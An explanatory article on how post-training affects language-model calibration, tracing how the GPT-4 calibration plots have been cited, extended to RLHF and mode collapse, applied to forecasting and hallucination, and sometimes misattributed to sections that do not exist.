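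They made no further selection for the other datasets, where CALIBER still had a lower ECE than RLCR. On GPQA, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.130 with RLCR. On SimpleQA, both CALIBER models were right only about 5% of the time and had ECEs of 0.30 and 0.40, so they were still far too confident about obscure facts after training on mathematics.

One rival method, which elicited confidence only before reasoning, produced a useless forecast with a good ECE. On mathematics, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 with this method, almost as low as with CALIBER, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely better than chance.

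Rewarding a model for confidence can even lower its ECE. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a model generate ten solutions to each problem and trained it to prefer those with the most confident answers. On easy science questions, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.161 to 0.051 while its accuracy stayed at 97%. A model that is right 97% of the time can't be overconfident by 16 points, so the original model must have been underconfident, and raising its confidence corrected this. The method doesn't protect against overconfidence in general, and on grade-school mathematics the same model's ECE hardly changed.

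### Evidence that the information survives

CFT, RLCR and CALIBER train a model on thousands of marked answers, which may teach it something new about its errors. Their success therefore doesn't show that this information was still in the model after ordinary post-training. Temperature scaling is better evidence because it adds only one number, so if the rescaled probabilities are informative, the information was already in the post-trained model.

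The Brier score can show whether repaired confidence contains information about individual answers. A forecaster who knows only that a model is right with frequency $a$, and states $a$ every time, gets a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. If repaired confidence scores lower, it must contain some of this information. The next table compares the two scores for the assistants in the adaptive temperature study.

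| Assistant and test | Constant forecast | Original | One temperature | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.249 | 0.313 | 0.295 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, MMLU | 0.249 | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.245 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.218 | 0.480 | 0.463 | 0.264 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.233 | 0.461 | 0.418 | 0.267 |
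| Qwen 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.177 | 0.304 | 0.262 | 0.188 |

On MMLU, the original probabilities of both Llama assistants were worse than a constant forecast. All three assistants beat it after adaptive scaling, and a single temperature was enough for two of them. Their probabilities still contained information about which answers were right, but were badly scaled. On TruthfulQA, no repair beat the constant forecast. The models' probabilities may never have distinguished the misconceptions they had absorbed from correct answers, so we can't attribute this failure to post-training without the same figures for their base versions.

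Models trained to reason may retain information about which of their answers are wrong, even when their stated confidence and answer probabilities don't reveal it. After RLVR on mathematics, Damani and colleagues' Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.47 for stated confidence and 0.52 for answer probabilities, so neither helped to identify wrong answers. But a linear classifier on the model's final hidden state reached 0.65. A second language model, trained to judge the finished solutions, reached 0.78, though it may have found errors that the first model could not detect.

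Post-training can also make a model worse at ranking its answers. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, for example, ranked its answers less well than the base model did. On exam questions, most of the calibration error after post-training seems to come from the scale of the model's confidence, which adjusting the temperature can largely correct. The smaller loss in ranking is harder to measure, because it requires comparing the base model and the assistant on the same questions, each at its own best temperature.

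## How the figure has been cited and misread

Citation counts don't show how often people have used the GPT-4 calibration plots, because they cover the whole technical report. Authors also cite the report for GPT-4's exam scores or to identify the model they tested. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, cites the report, probably for the plots given its subject, but a citation index would record the same entry if the paper only mentioned GPT-4 in passing. Individual papers and posts do show what people have used the plots for.

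### The opening premise of calibration papers

Researchers who study calibration mostly use the plots to introduce a problem they then measure or try to fix. In 2023, Tian and colleagues wrote that RLHF "can worsen" calibration, then tested whether assistants are better calibrated when asked for a percentage. In 2025, Leng and colleagues offered a possible explanation of OpenAI's result before turning to stated confidence. In 2026, Müller and colleagues set out to extend OpenAI's analysis to open-weight models.

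The plots support little more than the claim that post-training "can worsen" calibration. They cover one model, which is enough to show that this can happen but not that it usually does. Apple's 2025 paper *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses similar wording, "Post-training can break calibration", because its theory covers only training with a proper loss.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) make a broader claim in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, writing that post-training involves "a severe loss of calibration". They present this as their own finding, so it depends on the models they tested and not on GPT-4.

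A teaching page, 1Cademy's *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment*, keeps the word "can" but applies the result to "large language models" in general. It also gives GPT-4 as an example of a pretrained model whose probabilities match its accuracy. A student could easily conclude that the GPT-4 in ChatGPT was the well-calibrated model, but the public only ever had general access to post-trained versions.

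In March 2023, GPT-4's plot was too little evidence to claim that post-training reduces calibration in language models generally, but later evidence mostly supports the claim. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of open-weight models on MMLU and found that calibration error rose after post-training in every pair, though Müller and colleagues found an exception in Mistral's assistants.

The stronger claim that RLHF destroys calibration is still wrong as a general statement. "Destroys" implies that the model has lost the information, but in 2022 Anthropic largely restored an RLHF model's calibration by adjusting a single temperature. Assistants can also be fairly well calibrated without this adjustment. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, from the same month as OpenAI's plots, reports that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions,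 and suggests that calibration "may increase with scale".

If the GPT-4 in that study was the released assistant, as the comparison with GPT-3.5 suggests, the two results are compatible. Post-training could have left GPT-4 worse calibrated than its own base model but better calibrated than an older assistant. GPT-4 was also more accurate, which limits how overconfident it could be.

### From "post-training" to RLHF

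OpenAI's caption attributes the loss to post-training, but many people who repeat the finding attribute it to RLHF. A typical example, the entry *GPT-4 (OpenAI)* on the anonymous website Calibration Ledger, reads "RLHF post-training degraded calibration".

OpenAI's own terminology encourages readers to attribute the loss of calibration to RLHF. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on safety, names RLHF as the main method for shaping the launched model and includes SFT among the steps of RLHF. In this broad sense, "RLHF reduced GPT-4's calibration" means much the same as the figure's caption, which attributes the loss to post-training.

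Readers misread the figure when they take "RLHF" to mean only the reinforcement learning. The system card confirms that SFT came before PPO, so the plot labelled "ppo" includes the effects of both.

Attributing poor calibration to RLHF alone is also too narrow for other models, so "post-training" is the better term. The Apple researchers found significant miscalibration after DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning, and Xiao and colleagues chose three DPO-trained assistants as examples of poor calibration.

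### The dispute over mode collapse

The plots also came up in an argument about mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs. The argument began before GPT-4, with the LessWrong post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 put much of its probability on 97. The post linked such behaviour to RLHF, but it later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples without RLHF.

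A reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003. That model did not collapse onto 97. The researchers measured variety by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. On four prompts asking for random numbers, they saw no consistent pattern of higher entropy in the base model than in the fine-tuned ones.

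They finished the post before the GPT-4 report came out and later added a note about the report. In the note, they accepted that the plots showed an RLHF model with lower entropy, but they still knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more mode collapse than other fine-tuning.

One commenter was not persuaded by the experiments and wrote that the GPT-4 report "confirms" that reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's calibration. He gave at least as much weight to his own experience with poetry, where he found that text-davinci-003 kept writing sentimental poems while text-davinci-002 readily changed topic or form.

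Both sides treated the plots as evidence about entropy, which OpenAI did not report. In the running example, sharpening the probabilities from 0.70 and 0.10 to 0.97 and 0.01 lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.17. But a model with those sharper probabilities would be perfectly calibrated if it were right 97% of the time on such questions. The drop in GPT-4's calibration suggests lower entropy only if the model became overconfident. It probably did, but the published numbers don't establish that.

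The plots also cannot show whether RLHF causes more collapse than other fine-tuning, which is the question in the post's title. Answering it would require a comparison with GPT-4 after SFT alone.

The tasks also differ in how many good answers they have. An exam question has one right answer, so rewarding correctness favours one letter over the others. A request for a random number has many equally good answers. If all of them earn the same reward, the best distribution under a KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, so no variety is lost.

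Poetry is probably closer to the exam case, because raters may like some styles better than others. Suppose two styles are equally likely in the base model, and one earns 0.5 more reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the preferred style becomes about 150 ($e^5$) times as likely as the other. A mild preference can therefore remove nearly all the variety. The same mechanism could explain both the plots and the commenter's poems, though this doesn't mean that a model with one problem must have the other.

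The KL penalty does little to prevent sharpening when the base model already favours one option, although the Conjecture researchers had expected it to keep an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's.

The commenter had a better argument about measurement. A model that ends every story with a wedding may still have many choices of wording at every step, so its next-token entropy would be high even though its plots were all alike. He suggested comparing the meanings of whole outputs using embeddings, which represent texts as vectors. One of the researchers replied that they had tried this and given up because the method seemed to put similar outputs far apart.

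A later paper, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), also treats the effects of instruction tuning on variety and calibration as distinct. It compared matched base and instruction-tuned models on question answering. Instruction tuning changed the models' confidence and made the reasons they gave for their answers less varied, without improving calibration.

### From answer probabilities to forecasts

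Citations also often replace the probabilities of answer letters with the confidence a model states in words. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of 5,000 events from the prediction market site Manifold. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened only 60–75% of the time.

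In the LessWrong comments, several readers connected this to OpenAI's result. One wrote that chat models are poorly calibrated, while base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated. Gwern, who writes about language models, linked to the page with the plots and asked whether dynomight knew that OpenAI had reported that the RLHF version was badly calibrated.

A commenter called Sune objected that the plots are weak evidence about forecasts. If someone has a base model continue a story many times and counts the endings, the frequencies should be reasonable because the model is calibrated on text. But GPT-4 was writing its probability as a number, and a base model predicts which number a person would write next. Nothing in its training makes that number match how often the event happens. Another commenter added that if people round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a base model will too.

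Sune's objection fits the later finding that base models are much better calibrated when choosing a letter than when stating a percentage. GPT-4's forecasts may therefore have been poor for reasons unrelated to post-training, and dynomight had no base model to compare them with. One reader asked why the experiment had not used the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", which would have been much closer to OpenAI's method.

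The comments also mention a study in which GPT-4 entered a three-month forecasting tournament in 2023. Its forecasts were not significantly better than giving 50% to every question. Gwern noticed that they clustered around 60%, called them "mealy-mouthed", and remarked that the paper did not cite OpenAI's calibration result. But that result is a poor explanation for the clustering, because sharpening pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Answering 60% to most questions is a different problem, perhaps a learned habit of hedging.

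OpenAI discussed GPT-4's hedging in the system card, without calibration figures. It warned that cautious wording may itself lead users to trust the model too much, and that GPT-4 does not always admit its limitations accurately. That passage is more relevant than the calibration plots to what a chatbot tells users about its confidence.

### Hopes of an easy cure for hallucination

The same confusion led to some early optimism. The social media thread that described post-trained GPT-4 as underconfident also predicted that it would be quite easy to stop models from making things up. The writer argued that because the base model's confidence was well calibrated, users could ask for its confidence and ignore any answer where it was low.

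Filtering answers by confidence can reduce errors. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.95 in half of its answers and 0.45 in the rest, rejecting the second half cuts the error rate from 30% to 5% among the answers that remain. No cut-off helps if the model has the same confidence in every answer, however well calibrated it is. The filter also needs discrimination, the tendency to have higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones, and OpenAI's plots don't measure this.

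The proposal also applied the base model's result to a product that would use the post-trained model. It assumed that the model, when asked how confident it was, would give the probabilities shown in the plot. Models' stated confidence is still unreliable on hard questions, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam show.

OpenAI researchers have since connected calibration and hallucination in almost the opposite way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025 that a base model makes errors partly because pretraining calibrates it. The left-hand plot fits their premise that pretraining produces calibration. The thread was about detecting false answers, and their theory is about why a model produces them, so both could be right. A calibrated model may have to guess an obscure fact, but someone who can see that the guess has a low probability will know not to trust it.

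The opposite mistake is to assume that poor calibration after RLHF makes assistants hallucinate. A perfectly calibrated assistant would still give wrong answers, and users might check them less carefully. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* warns that the better calibration its own method provides may increase people's trust in outputs that are still wrong.

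### Citations to sections that don't exist

Some citations give the wrong location for the finding. In May 2025, *Alignment is not free*, a blog post from the company Variance, attributed a sentence to "§ 6.2 Calibration" of the GPT-4 system card. A revised version of the card, which mentions the image generator DALL-E 3, has no such section, and its section 6 contains only the acknowledgements. The sentence is not in that version's main text, which mentions calibration only once, in a list of topics for further research. The original card from March 2023 may have differed, but the technical report has no section 6.2 either.

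The post's author, mlin4589 (2025), repeated the attribution on Hacker News in *Alignment is not free*, crediting the system card with showing that the RLHF model was significantly less calibrated than the pretrained one. The finding is real, but it comes from the limitations section of the technical report. The author was otherwise careful, calling it speculation, "more of a hunch", that something similar explained the problem in the post.

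Calibration Ledger gives a different wrong location for the plot. Its entry places the plot in section 3.2 of the system card, then cites section 3.2 of the technical report. The system card has no section 3.2, and that section of the report is about predicting performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The entry also says the plot covers "multiple-choice benchmarks", when it covers only part of one benchmark. It names ECE as the metric but omits the values, although OpenAI printed them for the model both before and after post-training.

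The technical report and the system card are easy to confuse because OpenAI also published the system card in the report's PDF, where its page numbers start at 41. Even the correct figure number can mislead readers, because the system card has its own Figure 8, a chart of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test on which RLHF improved GPT-4's score.
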